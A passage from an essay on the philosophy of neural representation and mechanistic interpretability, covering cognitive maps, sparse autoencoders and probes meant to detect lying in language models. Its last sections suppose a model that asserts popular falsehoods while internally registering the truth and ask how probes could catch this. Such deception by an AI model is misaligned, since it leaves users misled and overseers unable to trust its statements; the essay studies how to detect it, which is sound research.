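In a 2023 commentary on the survey, Richmond objects that a concept can have a legitimate role in science without sorting brain activity neatly into two classes. In *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa see the ambiguity as a sign that the science is still developing. Favela and Machery have since moved partway towards this view. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*, a 2025 discussion hosted by Middlebrooks, they suggest that a vague term may help researchers in different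 fields communicate, as "gene" has in biology. Favela would still prefer to drop the term.

The survey makes it harder to defend a definition of representation by claiming that it captures what scientists already mean. The survey can't show that representations aren't real, because people can be unsure about real things.

### Who reads the map

In *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, Guest and Martin (2025) object to how researchers infer that the brain contains a cognitive map. An experimenter chooses features of a scene, such as a mountain range and a minaret, and looks for correlations between them and recordings from a participant's brain. The experimenter takes these correlations as evidence of an inner map that explains how the participant navigates.

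But a map has no effect on behaviour unless something reads it. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie made this objection in 1935, when he pointed out that a ship's charts don't control its movements. If a little person in the head reads the map, we have to explain how that person finds the way, perhaps with another map, and the explanation never ends. The title of Guest and Martin's paper comes from Dretske's remark that a recipe for a cake can't include a cake, even a small one, among the ingredients. Guest and Martin think "cognitive map" should name the ability that needs explaining rather than the explanation.

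This is a strong objection to relying on correlations, but a mechanism can use a map without a little reader inside it, as the toy car's pin and slot show. In a network, we can check what reads the information. Gurnee and Tegmark used their own probe to recover coordinates from Llama-2, whereas the Sokoban network's own weights extend its plan, and the plan affects its next move.

### Predicting an edit and detecting a lie

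Researchers who want to know what an edit will do can often leave the dispute about realism open. The sparse autoencoder, a common tool, breaks activation vectors into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. With different settings, one direction may split into several more specific ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* questions the assumption that makes this splitting look like a failure, which is that the network has a single true set of parts. Biologists study both cells and organs, and neither level is the only correct one. The paper recommends judging a set of parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. The Golden Gate Bridge edit, for example, works whether we label the direction "Golden Gate Bridge" or "famous bridge in San Francisco".

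To lie, on the usual philosophical definition, is to assert something one doesn't believe, so a lie detector that reads activations has to find something like a belief and show that the model's statement conflicts with it. In "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023), Azaria and Mitchell decoded the truth of statements from a model's activations. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes had trouble generalising, and argued that a state is a belief only if it also causes behaviour that suits its content. Marks and Tegmark responded with interventions and new datasets.

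Suppose a probe finds a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and we test it on 1,000 statements. Most people are right about 950 of them and wrong about the other 50. A direction that tracked popular opinion would still match the truth 95 per cent of the time. On the 950 statements, the labels "true" and "widely believed" would predict the effect of an edit equally well. But if the model repeated a popular mistake while another of its states registered the truth, a lie detector based on this direction would classify the model as honest.

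Egan or Richmond could reply that anyone looking for lies cares about exactly those 50 cases, so "true" is a bad label for that purpose. This is a good reply, and it leads to the same experiments a realist would run. The views differ if two descriptions do equally well on every test, but the model believes its statement according to only one of them. Dennett could say that no further fact determines which is right. It would then be hard to justify accusing the model of lying, because the accusation would depend on which description we had chosen.

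Defining deception by its effects avoids the question of what the model believes. On one definition that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* considers, a model deceives if it persistently gives misleading answers where users will predictably misinterpret them. But then we wouldn't need to read the model's activations to identify deception, because we could do so from its answers and their effects on users.
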